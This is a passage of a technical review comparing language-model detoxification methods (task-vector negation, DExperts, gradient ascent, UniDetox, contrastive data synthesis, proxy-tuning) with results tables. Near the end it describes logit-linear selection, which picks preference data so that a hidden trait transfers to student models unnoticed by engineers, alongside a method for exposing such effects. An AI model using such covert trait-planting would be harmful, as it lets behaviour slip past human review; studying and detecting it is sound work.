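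| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |

Negation cut the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8. Corpus perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, but this rise is less informative than it looks, because Ilharco and colleagues decided in advance to choose λ so that perplexity rose by at most 0.5. The finding is how much toxicity negation removed within that limit.

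Negation helped smaller models less. Toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8% for GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% for GPT-2 Small. A random vector brought GPT-2 Small to 3.2%, so with 1,000 samples the improvement from negation could be due to chance. Ilharco and colleagues also tried the openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. GPT-2 Large again became less toxic with little change in corpus perplexity, but it still produced plenty of toxic text from the most provocative openings.

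### What the controls rule out

To test whether any edit of the same size would have the same effect, Ilharco and colleagues tried a random vector scaled to match the task vector's size in every layer. Neither toxicity nor perplexity changed, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) made the same comparison in a robot-control model. Negation stopped the model from completing a task at all, while a random edit of equal size reduced its success by only about 25%.

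One baseline fine-tunes GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (toxicity scores below 0.2) to test whether good examples alone would do as well as negation. Negation did better on both toxicity and perplexity, but the toxicity margin was narrow, at 8 toxic texts per thousand against 18. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The comparison also favored negation, because only the negated model was tuned by searching over strengths.

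Gradient ascent is the most direct way to unlearn something. It reverses ordinary fine-tuning, making the training text less probable instead of more. After gradient ascent on toxic comments, none of GPT-2's outputs counted as toxic, but its corpus perplexity exceeded 10¹⁰. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000. This model did far worse because it confidently predicted the wrong tokens. The probability of a toxic comment can always fall further, so the training has no natural stopping point, and it damages the rest of the model as it continues.

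Negation is nevertheless a close relative of gradient ascent. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, analyse what happens when a program takes a single training step using the whole dataset. The gradient g is the direction in which the training error rises fastest. Training takes a small step of size η the opposite way, so τ = −ηg. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why adding task vectors works, but the sign is easy to flip:

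θ − λτ = θ + ληg

This is exactly one step of gradient ascent, but the two methods differ over more steps. Gradient ascent recalculates the gradient after each step, at points where the error is already higher, and nothing makes its steps shrink. Negation adds up the gradients from the anti-expert's training, which usually shrink as the anti-expert learns, and then reverses the total.

The equation is exact only for one step of plain gradient descent. Ilharco and colleagues used many steps of AdamW, a more elaborate algorithm. The equation may still be a fair approximation, since Zhou and colleagues found on image tasks that the gradients from the first five passes through the data pointed in much the same direction.

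If gradient ascent fails because it goes too far, applying only part of its weight change should help. Ilharco and colleagues tried this on image classifiers by blending the base model's weights with those of the model trained by gradient ascent. The blend gave a better trade-off than negation between forgetting the target task and keeping the control task. The gradient ascent in the GPT-2 table is therefore a weak baseline, and its failure does not show that negation is the best way to unlearn.

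### The image test

The clearest evidence that negation is selective comes from CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches pictures with captions. It classifies a photograph by picking the best-fitting caption from a list. Ilharco and colleagues made task vectors for eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs, car models and satellite images, and subtracted them one at a time. For each task they used the largest strength that preserved at least 95% of the base model's accuracy on ImageNet, the control task. The results for ViT-L/14, the largest of three versions of CLIP, were:

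| Model | Average accuracy on target tasks | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Negated task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

Negation and the random vector both lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, but negation lowered accuracy on the target tasks by 45.8 points, compared with 3.9 for the random vector.

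Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. To be wrong that often, the edited model must still have distinguished many of the digits and matched them with the wrong captions. At least some of the knowledge therefore seems to have survived negation, which researchers usually describe as "forgetting".

On photographs of scenes such as churches and towers, negation lowered accuracy only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that these pictures were too similar to those in ImageNet, but leaving similar classes out of the control task made little difference. The gain from the original fine-tuning was a better predictor of the drop. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 14 points on scenes and 39 on house numbers, and negation lowered it by 18 and 52 points. If fine-tuning barely improves a model, the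 task vector gives no clear direction to reverse.

Negation is less suitable for a behaviour that the base model already shows strongly. GPT-2 was a favourable case because fine-tuning raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. For harder cases, Ilharco and colleagues suggest adding a task vector made by gradient ascent instead.

### Why the cost does not compare with that of DExperts

Perplexity rose by 0.5 points under negation and by 7 points under DExperts, but these figures can't be used to compare the damage done by the two methods. Liu and colleagues measured output perplexity, whereas Ilharco and colleagues measured corpus perplexity, which does not assess what the edited model writes. Wikipedia is also a lenient test for damage, because it contains few insults and little of the casual language of online comments.

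Standard DExperts has no usable corpus perplexity, because its cutoff gives zero probability to every token outside the base model's nucleus. A single such token in the Wikipedia text would make the perplexity infinite.

The toxicity figures aren't comparable either. The 0.128 for DExperts is a toxicity probability over 25 continuations of harmless openings, scored by Perspective. The 0.8% for negation is the fraction of outputs that Detoxify scored as toxic after one provocative opening. A fair comparison requires running both methods on the same openings with the same scorers.

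### Why both models need the same starting point

Subtracting weights one by one only makes sense if each weight has the same role in both models. Task-vector negation therefore can't use small experts or anti-experts like those in DExperts, since most of GPT-2 Large's weights have no counterpart in GPT-2 Small.

A task vector from one model can have the wrong effect on another with the same architecture, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose that in one model the first unit responds to insults and the second to dates, while in another model the roles are reversed. If the next layer's weights are reordered to match, both models behave identically. But a task vector that weakens the first unit would suppress insults in one model and dates in the other. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights too little to reorder the units, so they stay in the same order in a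 base model and its anti-expert.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, measured what happens without this alignment, using two CLIP models with the same architecture but trained on different image collections. Adding the first model's task vectors to the second, which was meant to raise its accuracy, lowered it by 22 points on house numbers and 7.6 points on satellite images. After they reordered the vectors' entries to match the second model's units, the vectors raised accuracy by 3.6 and 5 points. Ordinary fine-tuning achieves far more, so the reordering fixed only part of the mismatch.

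Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, get around the problem by comparing how fine-tuning changes a model's output. They record how fine-tuning changes the match between each sample picture and each class name. This table of changes has the same shape for every model, so they can reverse its signs and calculate the edit to a different model's last layer that comes closest to producing the reversed changes. The method lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the target task and by 4.5 points on the control task. Park and Cho tested it on models that match images or sounds with text, and it may not carry over to text generators such as GPT-2.

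### Why negation can work at all

It isn't obvious why reversing a training run should weaken one behaviour and spare the others, but the angles between task vectors may help explain it. Ilharco and colleagues found that most of their CLIP task vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other. The main exceptions were vectors for related tasks, such as two that both involved satellite images. The researchers speculate that this allows task vectors to be added together with little interference, and the same reasoning would apply to subtraction.

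The argument assumes that perpendicular changes to the weights have independent effects on behaviour, but the random vectors are a reason to doubt this. With hundreds of millions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given task vector, yet random vectors still lower CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points. At best, perpendicularity could explain why other abilities survive, but not why the target behaviour weakens.

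A linear relationship between weights and logits would explain that. If logits changed in exact proportion to the weights, reversing an edit that raised an insult's logit by 1.5 would lower it by 1.5, and subtracting weights would have the same effect as subtracting logits. But neural networks are only approximately linear, and only close to their starting weights. In the two-weight example, the anti-expert raised the logit by 1.5, from 2 to 3.5, while negation lowered it by only 1.1, to 0.9. This gap widens as λ grows.

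In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether CLIP is close enough to linear for this explanation to hold. They replaced the model with its linear approximation around the starting weights and applied the same task vectors. Accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks dropped significantly, so fine-tuning must have relied on non-linear effects too.

Negation, however, worked better on the linear approximation, where it reduced accuracy on the target tasks to 12.1%, compared with 18.0% in the ordinary ViT-L/14. Fine-tuning on the approximation as well reduced it to 7.9%. ImageNet accuracy was about 72% in all three cases. Linearity therefore doesn't accurately describe how CLIP learns, but making the model linear before subtracting a task vector is useful.

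Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic requires weight disentanglement, which means that moving along a task vector changes the model's output on that task's inputs and on no others. CLIP came close to this at small strengths, but interference grew when they scaled the vectors beyond their original length. The property seems to come from pre-training, the long first phase of training on general data. When they fine-tuned copies of a smaller network from random weights, the copies averaged 48.5% on their own tasks. Adding all eight task vectors to the random starting weights gave only 5.5%, barely above the 5.3% before any training. A follow-up, *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026), adds a penalty during linearised fine-tuning to encourage disentanglement.

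Weight disentanglement has two weaknesses as an explanation. First, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that it is mathematically equivalent to the success of task arithmetic, and they leave open how pre-training produces it. Second, it assumes that different tasks have different inputs. This is reasonable for traffic signs and satellite images, but it fails for the toxic behaviour that negation removed from GPT-2, because a toxic continuation and a polite one can follow the same opening.

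In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove, without assuming linearity, that negation can work. But their proof is for a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head (the part that combines information from different tokens). GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with 20 heads each. Every task in the proof is a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on whether a certain pattern or its opposite appears more often in the input. A number α between −1 and 1 describes how similar the patterns of two tasks are.

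The proof applies to a model formed by adding the first task's vector and subtracting λ times the second's. If the tasks are unrelated (α = 0), the model fails at the second task and can still do the first, with an error that grows in proportion to λ. If they contradict each other (α < 0), negation also works as long as λ is not too large. If they are similar (α > 0), removing one without the other gets harder as α increases.

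The proof also starts from random weights, so the model had never learned the second task. For unrelated tasks, even λ = 0 counts as successful forgetting. GPT-2 had already learned to write toxic text before the edit, so the theorem is more informative about what negation preserves than about what it removes.

Experiments with larger models are consistent with the prediction about similarity. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell odd digits from even ones and used the colours of the digits to control how similar two versions of the task were. When the versions were unrelated, negation reduced accuracy on the second from 95.6% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing, while accuracy on the first stayed at 95.0%. When they were very similar, no negation strength removed the second while preserving the first.

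They also trained Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, and then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's text and the original fell by 37% for that book, almost as much (35%) for its sequel, and by 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. Negating a toxicity vector could likewise weaken the model's ability to produce text that resembles toxic comments, such as blunt criticism and frank discussion of abuse, as well as any useful knowledge the anti-expert may carry.

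## Both methods in one toxicity test on four models

In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) compared DExperts and negation directly, which the original experiments did not do. They ran both methods on the same four models, with the same openings and scorers. There is reason to expect similar results, because the two methods are the same operation under one simplifying assumption.

### When subtracting weights equals subtracting logits

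Suppose a model's logits depended linearly on its weights. Changing the weights from θ to θ + d would then change the logits from z to z + Jd, where J is the matrix of changes in each logit per unit change in each weight.

The anti-expert has the weights θ + τ, so its logits are

z⁻ = z + Jτ, which means that Jτ = z⁻ − z

The negated model has the weights θ − λτ, so its logits are

z − λJτ = z − λ(z⁻ − z) = (1 + λ)z − λz⁻

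This is the formula for DExperts without an expert, with λ in place of α. If the assumption held, editing the weights once would give each word the same probability as subtracting logits at every token with α equal to λ.

Lu and colleagues write the strength of the logit contrast as β and use log probabilities instead of logits, which makes no difference after softmax. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) shows how this strength interacts with temperature, a number that divides the logits to make sampling more or less random. Temperature only rescales the two coefficients. At β = 1.5 the formula is 2.5z − 1.5z⁻, and a temperature of 2.5 turns it into z − 0.6z⁻. A higher temperature can therefore undo the sharpening from strong steering while keeping the subtraction.

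Real models are not linear. In the earlier example with two weights, the logit of an insult is their product, the base weights are (1, 2) and the task vector is (0.4, 0.5). Negation gives the insult a logit of

(1 − 0.4λ)(2 − 0.5λ) = 2 − 1.3λ + 0.2λ²

while the logit contrast gives 2 − 1.5λ. The gap between them is 0.2λ(1 + λ), which is 0.02 at λ = 0.1, 0.4 at λ = 1 and 2.4 at λ = 3.

For a model of any size, expanding both expressions to second order gives a gap of ½λ(1 + λ)τᵀHτ in each logit, where τᵀHτ measures how sharply the logit curves along the task vector. The gap grows with the square of the vector's length, so doubling the length quadruples it. The two methods can therefore produce noticeably different logits even at a low strength if the anti-expert has moved far from the base model. Both kinds of subtraction would, however, have exactly the same effect on the CLIP models that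 Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned on a linear approximation, because those models' outputs are linear in the weights.

### Text that pushes the weights the other way

Lu and colleagues use a related approximation to connect the logit contrast to training. For a whole text x, they define the contrast score as the difference between its log probabilities under the base model and under the anti-expert:

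s(x) = log p(x) − log p⁻(x)

The anti-expert's weights differ from the base model's by τ. To first order, its log probability for x is therefore log p(x) + τ · ∇log p(x), where the gradient ∇log p(x) is the direction in which the weights should move to make x more probable. Substituting this gives

s(x) ≈ −τ · ∇log p(x)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. It is positive when the two directions roughly agree. Suppose the task vector is again (0.4, 0.5) and two texts have gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 0.2). Their dot products with the task vector are 0.9 and −0.3, so their contrast scores are −0.9 and 0.3. Fine-tuning on the second text moves the weights slightly along (−1, 0.2), which is partly against the task vector. Training on text with a high contrast score therefore has some of the effect of negation.

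A positive dot product guarantees only that the movement goes partly against τ, and the rest can go in any direction. The approximation also needs the anti-expert to be close to the base model. Like the link between negation and gradient ascent, it gets worse with longer training. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that the error in treating a task vector as a gradient grows with the square of the step size, and Zhou and colleagues trace part of it to the curvature of the training error. Lu and colleagues trained their GPT-2 anti-expert with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, for nearly 19,000 steps (three passes over 25,150 examples in batches of four).

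### One test for both methods

The four base models were GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, released between 2019 and 2023. The last three have about 7 billion parameters each. Lu and colleagues trained the anti-experts only on the statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion in the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset. The openings came from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, many of which are hateful but contain no swear words. Some openings were about people with physical or mental disabilities, whom the training examples did not cover.

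Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 940 openings, and the Detoxify classifier scored them for toxicity. Perplexity was computed with LLaMA2-7B, so it is probably biased in favor of the text that LLaMA2 itself wrote. The control task, MMLU, has four answers per question, so random guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

Lu and colleagues tested only the version of DExperts without an expert. They tuned β and λ separately for each model on 896 other openings, looking for the values that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity within a limit.

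| Model | Method | Toxicity probability, groups in training | Toxicity probability, unseen groups | Output perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 0.53 | 0.41 | 17.28 | 32.07% |
| | DExperts, β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 18.12 | 30.83% |
| | Negation, λ = 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 17.64 | 29.92% |
| OPT-6.7B | None | 0.78 | 0.82 | 17.30 | 34.36% |
| | DExperts, β = 1.8 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 28.19 | 35.40% |
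| | Negation, λ = 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 25.89 | 30.70% |
| Falcon-7B | None | 0.60 | 0.53 | 10.69 | 39.32% |
| | DExperts, β = 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 28.71 | 37.88% |
| | Negation, λ = 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 32.71 | 29.85% |
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 0.58 | 0.49 | 8.56 | 41.74% |
| | DExperts, β = 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 9.91 | 39.71% |
| | Negation, λ = 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 9.39 | 41.02% |

On Falcon, DExperts was clearly better. It halved the toxicity probability, from 0.60 to 0.30, although perplexity rose from 10.69 to 28.71. Negation raised perplexity further, to 32.71, and lowered toxicity only to 0.52. It also lowered Falcon's MMLU score by 9.5 points, about two thirds of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The text remained as varied as before (Dist-3 stayed at 0.46), so the higher perplexity suggests incoherence more than repetition.

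On OPT the order reversed, and negation removed more toxicity than DExperts for both familiar and unseen groups. Negation also raised perplexity less, but it lowered MMLU by 3.7 points, while DExperts barely changed it. The reversal nearly disappeared when Lu and colleagues rescored the continuations with a different classifier, Perspective API. Both methods then had a toxicity probability of 0.44 for familiar groups, and for unseen groups DExperts scored 0.41 and negation 0.40. On Falcon, the same rescoring widened the advantage of DExperts, which scored 0.11 to negation's 0.37.

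Both methods reduced toxicity towards people with disabilities about as much as towards the groups in the training data. On Falcon, DExperts cut toxicity by 53% for the unseen groups and 50% for the groups in the training data. The anti-expert must have learned something more general than toxicity towards specific groups. But this is a fairly easy form of generalisation. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who use the same division in *Detoxification for LLM*, point out that it tests new categories of toxicity rather than new sources of text.

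Shao and colleagues also reran DExperts, but not negation, on the same four models and got similar numbers, including 0.29 on Falcon at a perplexity of 28.19. Several of their GPT-2 figures are identical to the earlier ones, so the rerun may not be entirely independent.

### The perplexity limit

On each model, Lu and colleagues let the other methods reach a perplexity up to 10% above the highest that their own method, UniDetox, had reached. The other methods could therefore raise perplexity much more on some models than on others.

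On GPT-2 XL, the test results imply a perplexity limit of about 16.8, below the unsteered model's 17.28. Only the weakest settings could come close to that limit, so the small improvements on GPT-2 XL are weak evidence of what either method can do. On LLaMA2 the limit was about 9.9, only 16% above the unsteered model. On Falcon it was about 34.8, more than three times the unsteered perplexity, because one UniDetox run went badly and reached 31.61. Another UniDetox run on Falcon, with a looser plausibility cutoff and less training, had a perplexity of 14.87. If that run had set the limit, neither DExperts at 28.71 nor negation at 32.71 would have qualified. On OPT, both methods ended far above the limit of about 18.2 that the test results imply. Perplexity may have differed on the openings used for tuning, but probably not by that much.

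This problem doesn't change the result on Falcon, because DExperts was better on toxicity, perplexity and MMLU at once. On LLaMA2, negation might have removed some toxicity under a looser limit, which the table doesn't rule out.

The test also omits the expert from DExperts. In the original experiments, adding the expert kept the text fluent and lowered both toxicity and perplexity, so the full method could have had a wider lead. Leaving out the expert makes the comparison cleaner, though, because negation has no expert either and both methods use exactly the same anti-expert.

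Continuations of 20 tokens are too short to show whether a steered model stays coherent over a page. The base models also behave differently from the chat models most people use now, which makes them a poor substitute for models that can follow a written request for safe output. When Lu and colleagues placed such a request before each opening, the longer version raised GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 0.53 to 0.63.

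### The same strength does not mean the same dose

The results are strong evidence against reusing a steering strength that works well on one model on another. With λ = 0.14, negation produced text with a perplexity of 25.81 on OPT, 72.77 on LLaMA2 and 275.51 on Falcon, which is about 1.5, 8.5 and 26 times that of the unsteered models.

λ scales the task vector, so its effect depends on how far fine-tuning moved the weights and how sensitive the model is to movement in that direction. The same training recipe can produce a mild vector for one model and a destructive one for another. The smallest nonzero λ that Ilharco and colleagues tried was 0.1, slightly above the tuned value of 0.09 for Falcon, which had already tripled that model's perplexity.

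DExperts varied less but was also unstable. With β = 1.8, its perplexity rose to 25.92 on OPT and 69.27 on GPT-2 XL. LM-Steer, which subtracts a learned shift from the model's internal representation of each word, reached a perplexity of 52.35 on OPT but only 10.16 on LLaMA2 at the same strength.

These figures also test the algebra. If logits were linear in the weights, λ and β would be interchangeable, and λ = 0.14 would be a much milder intervention than β = 1.5. Yet on Falcon, λ = 0.14 raised perplexity to almost ten times the level that β = 1.5 did. The original DExperts has a plausibility cutoff, which an edited model lacks, and this could account for part of the difference. The rest is most likely because the anti-expert lay well outside the region where Falcon's logits are roughly linear in its weights. The formula explains why both methods push in a similar direction, but it doesn't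 help in choosing how strongly to apply them.

### UniDetox writes its own training data

UniDetox uses the logit contrast to generate text and then fine-tunes models on that text. Any language model can train on text, so the models do not need to share a vocabulary or an architecture.

Lu and colleagues generated 640 texts of up to 256 tokens with GPT-2 XL, without a prompt. At each step, they applied the one-tenth cutoff of Li and colleagues, then sampled among the remaining tokens in proportion to the base probability divided by the anti-expert's. In the example of the new manager, this changes the probability of "useless" from 50% to 25%, "friendly" from 30% to 45%, and "young" from 20% to 30%. Unlike DExperts, this rule does not multiply the ratio by the base probability again, so only the ratio matters once a token passes the cutoff.

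The texts read like garbled news. "Mr", "said" and "new" are among their most characteristic words, and in one text Major League Baseball receives its first female Major League Soccer coach. A classifier of political leaning rated 30% of the texts right-leaning and 45% left-leaning, compared with 23% and 51% of ordinary GPT-2 text. Lu and colleagues welcome this as a more balanced mix. It also suggests that the contrast changed more than toxicity.

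They then fine-tuned all four models on the same 640 texts. They chose the number of training steps on GPT-2 XL and reused it for the others. With the higher of two learning rates, which control the size of each training step, the results were:

| Model | Toxicity probability, groups in training | Toxicity probability, unseen groups | Output perplexity | Dist-3 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53 → 0.40 | 0.41 → 0.25 | 17.28 → 10.38 | 0.46 → 0.41 | 32.07% → 31.42% |
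| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 → 0.28 | 0.82 → 0.17 | 17.30 → 10.62 | 0.44 → 0.30 | 34.36% → 30.18% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 → 0.33 | 0.53 → 0.27 | 10.69 → 7.85 | 0.46 → 0.25 | 39.32% → 33.96% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.58 → 0.29 | 0.49 → 0.26 | 8.56 → 7.70 | 0.45 → 0.27 | 41.74% → 36.25% |

UniDetox greatly reduces toxicity, and on OPT and LLaMA2 neither DExperts nor negation reduces it nearly as much. Lu and colleagues report that UniDetox also detoxifies Falcon best, but their table shows DExperts slightly ahead on that model, at 0.30 against 0.33, and with a higher MMLU score.

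The lower perplexity is not an improvement, because the models were also writing more repetitive text. Dist-3 fell by more than 40% on Falcon and by 40% on LLaMA2. At eight texts per step, 3,000 steps amount to about 38 passes through the same 640 texts. The effect of this repetition is visible in the continuations Lu and colleagues print for an opening about prejudice against bisexual people. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL and OPT both continued with "a new study released Wednesday that found that nearly half of Americans", so the models seem to have become less toxic partly by writing more like a newspaper.

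Imitating GPT-2 accounts for some of the effect even without a contrast. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary GPT-2 text, toxicity fell from 0.78 to 0.61 on OPT and from 0.60 to 0.46 on Falcon. The Falcon result was better than negation's, but toxicity barely changed on LLaMA2. The contrast evidently adds something, but the models also trained for fewer steps on the ordinary text, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much.

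Lu and colleagues present reusing one setting across models as a main advantage of UniDetox, and it does save time. Fine-tuning an anti-expert for each of the four models took 23.5 hours on one graphics card, while UniDetox needed 2.5 hours for its single anti-expert and 1.9 hours for the rest. But with the lower learning rate, the same UniDetox setting worked less well on some models than on others. It tripled Falcon's perplexity while lowering GPT-2's, and it lowered LLaMA2's MMLU score by 4.4 points while reducing its toxicity from 0.58 to 0.55.

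The method also failed on LLaMA2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained to hold safe conversations. At the lower learning rate, toxicity rose from 0.39 to 0.44 and perplexity from 3.77 to 14.57, while the MMLU score fell from 43.44% to 34.55%. Training on imitation news from a weaker model probably undid some of the chat training.

### Distilling contrasts into text since UniDetox

Shao and colleagues start from hateful text and rewrite it. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters receives a hateful statement with the instruction to rephrase it harmlessly, while a smaller anti-expert of the same family lowers the logits of suspicious tokens. The program measures how much the two models disagree about the next token, a quantity δ, and sets the strength to

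α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The strength α is zero when the base model and the anti-expert agree, and approaches 1 as their disagreement grows. The method then selects the tokens that the anti-expert favours most strongly relative to the base model, and subtracts α|z⁻| from their logits. All other tokens keep their scores. Adjusting the strength is a sensible response to the tuning problem, but the penalty is odd, because adding 10 to every anti-expert logit would change it without changing the anti-expert's probabilities.

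From several rewrites of each statement, the program keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and closeness to the original. Fine-tuning on 640 of these rewrites reduced toxicity more than UniDetox did on all four models. To find out how much of this comes from the contrast, Shao and colleagues also made rewrites with the instruction alone, and with an ordinary logit contrast. For the groups in the training data, the toxicity probabilities were:

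| Model | Before | Instruction only | With ordinary contrast | With adjustable contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Most of the improvement on these models comes from asking a capable model to rephrase the text. The contrast adds a useful amount on LLaMA2 but little on OPT. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, the contrast added much more, lowering toxicity from 0.48 with the instruction alone to 0.26. The adjustable version is not consistently better than the ordinary one on the four models.

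Lower toxicity again came with less variety and fluency. On Falcon, Dist-3 fell from 0.46 to 0.21, perplexity rose from 10.72 to 24.96, and MMLU fell by 4.2 points. Politely worded text can also still be harmful. One of the rewrites that Shao and colleagues print includes "I can't help but feel uneasy when a black male enters my bookshop".

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, use the same idea to add a behaviour. Their expert is a chat model, and they subtract the log probabilities of the same model before its chat training. They use this contrast to generate answers to 250,333 user requests, then train other models on those answers. In all nine pairings of teacher and student, these students scored higher than students trained on the teacher's ordinary answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares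 answers. When Gemma-3-27B taught Llama-3.1-8B, the score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, rose from 48.30 to 54.12. A judge model rated the contrastive and ordinary answers about equally good, so the contrast seems to have helped by isolating what chat training had changed.

Ichinose and colleagues also test the first-order argument directly. If contrast text carries a weight difference, fine-tuning the original model on it should move the weights in the direction of that difference. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On the Olmo-3 models, ordinary answers gave values between 0.11 and 0.13, and contrast answers gave values between 0.13 and 0.15. Random directions would give almost exactly zero, so the alignment is real, and the contrast strengthens it. But a cosine of 0.15 means that only about 2%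 of the squared length of the change lies along the intended direction. Training on contrast text is therefore a loose substitute for adding or subtracting a task vector, and the remaining 98% could cause side effects.

A contrast can also select text that already exists. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes logit-linear selection, which works on preference data, meaning pairs of answers of which one is marked as better. For a prompt x with the better answer y⁺ and the worse answer y⁻, the method scores the pair as

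w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

where s is an instruction that describes some trait. The score is high if the instruction makes the model favour the better answer more strongly than it otherwise would. The program keeps the pairs with the highest scores, adjusted for length, and a student model trains on them without ever receiving the instruction.

The trait still became stronger than in students trained on randomly chosen pairs, both in the model that had scored the pairs and in four unrelated models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nobody had rewritten the data, so an engineer reading the pairs one by one could easily miss what they had in common. The same paper tests SALVE, a method for exposing such effects, which used the selected data to recover prompts that reflect the hidden trait.

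## Steering larger chat models at each token

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it at all if the owner keeps the weights private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small model instead and add the resulting change in its logits to the logits of the large model. Their method, proxy-tuning, draws each token from

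P̃ = softmax( z + z⁺ − z⁻ )

where z comes from the large model, z⁺ from the small model after tuning, and z⁻ from the same small model before tuning. This is the DExperts formula with a steering strength of 1. Liu and colleagues keep the names "expert" and "anti-expert", but nobody trained this anti-expert to misbehave.

### What a 7-billion-parameter pair can transfer

The main experiment used Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The small pair was the 7-billion-parameter base model and its chat version, which Meta had trained on sample conversations and human ratings. It steered the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. The table compares these steered models with Meta's chat versions of the larger models.

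| Model | Toxic outputs | True and informative answers | Multiple-choice truthfulness | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat version alone | 0.0% | 81.3% | 55.9% | 23.0% |
| 13B base | 70.4% | 49.1% | 38.6% | 6.6% |
| 13B steered | 0.1% | 82.0% | 57.4% | 26.4% |
| 13B chat version | 0.0% | 80.4% | 61.6% | 32.4% |
| 70B base | 67.4% | 53.9% | 42.3% | 9.6% |
| 70B steered | 0.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% | 32.0% |
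| 70B chat version | 0.0% | 79.6% | 68.3% | 51.8% |

The toxicity test gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group and checks whether it adds another. Steering almost eliminated toxic outputs, but this test is easier than the one used for GPT-2 because a chat model can refuse. In one example, the steered 13B model responds to insults about disabled people by saying that it cannot promote such beliefs. The small chat model scored 0% by itself, so the result shows that its refusals carry over to a larger model. The test doesn't measure whether the steered model also refuses harmless requests.

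The truthfulness columns come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. When the 70B models answered in their own words, 92.3% of the steered model's answers were true, versus 85.8% for Meta's chat version, and the steered model was only one point less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can destroy knowledge that steering leaves intact. But Meta's version scored 9 points higher when the questions were multiple-choice.

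Part of the gain in free-form answers probably comes from a more cautious style. Steering greatly raised the probability of words in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". When Liu and colleagues increased the steering strength from 0.2 to 2, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering led to more refusals.

Steering fell furthest short on arithmetic. The steered 70B model solved 32.0% of the problems, compared with 51.8% for Meta's chat version. Steering therefore closed only 53% of the gap between the base model and the chat version. The often-quoted average of 88% combines this result with four others, including 121% for free-form truthfulness. An expert fine-tuned on arithmetic raised the steered 70B model to 53.9%, still well below the 67.9% from fine-tuning the large model directly.

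In programming, steering a large model with a small specialised one sometimes worked no better than using the small model alone. On one test, a 7B model specialised in code solved 68.9% of the problems within ten attempts, while the 13B model it steered solved 65.7%.

Proxy-tuning has no plausibility cutoff, so it can introduce formats that the large model would almost never use. More than 99.7% of the steered arithmetic answers gave the result after four hash marks, a convention that only the expert had learned. But the steering changed the most probable token at only 14% to 25% of positions, depending on the test, and most often near the start of an answer. Steering only the first few tokens did not work well, because the base model soon went back to repeating itself endlessly. Generation took about 1.5 times as long as with a directly tuned model at 70B, and 2.4 times as long at 13B.

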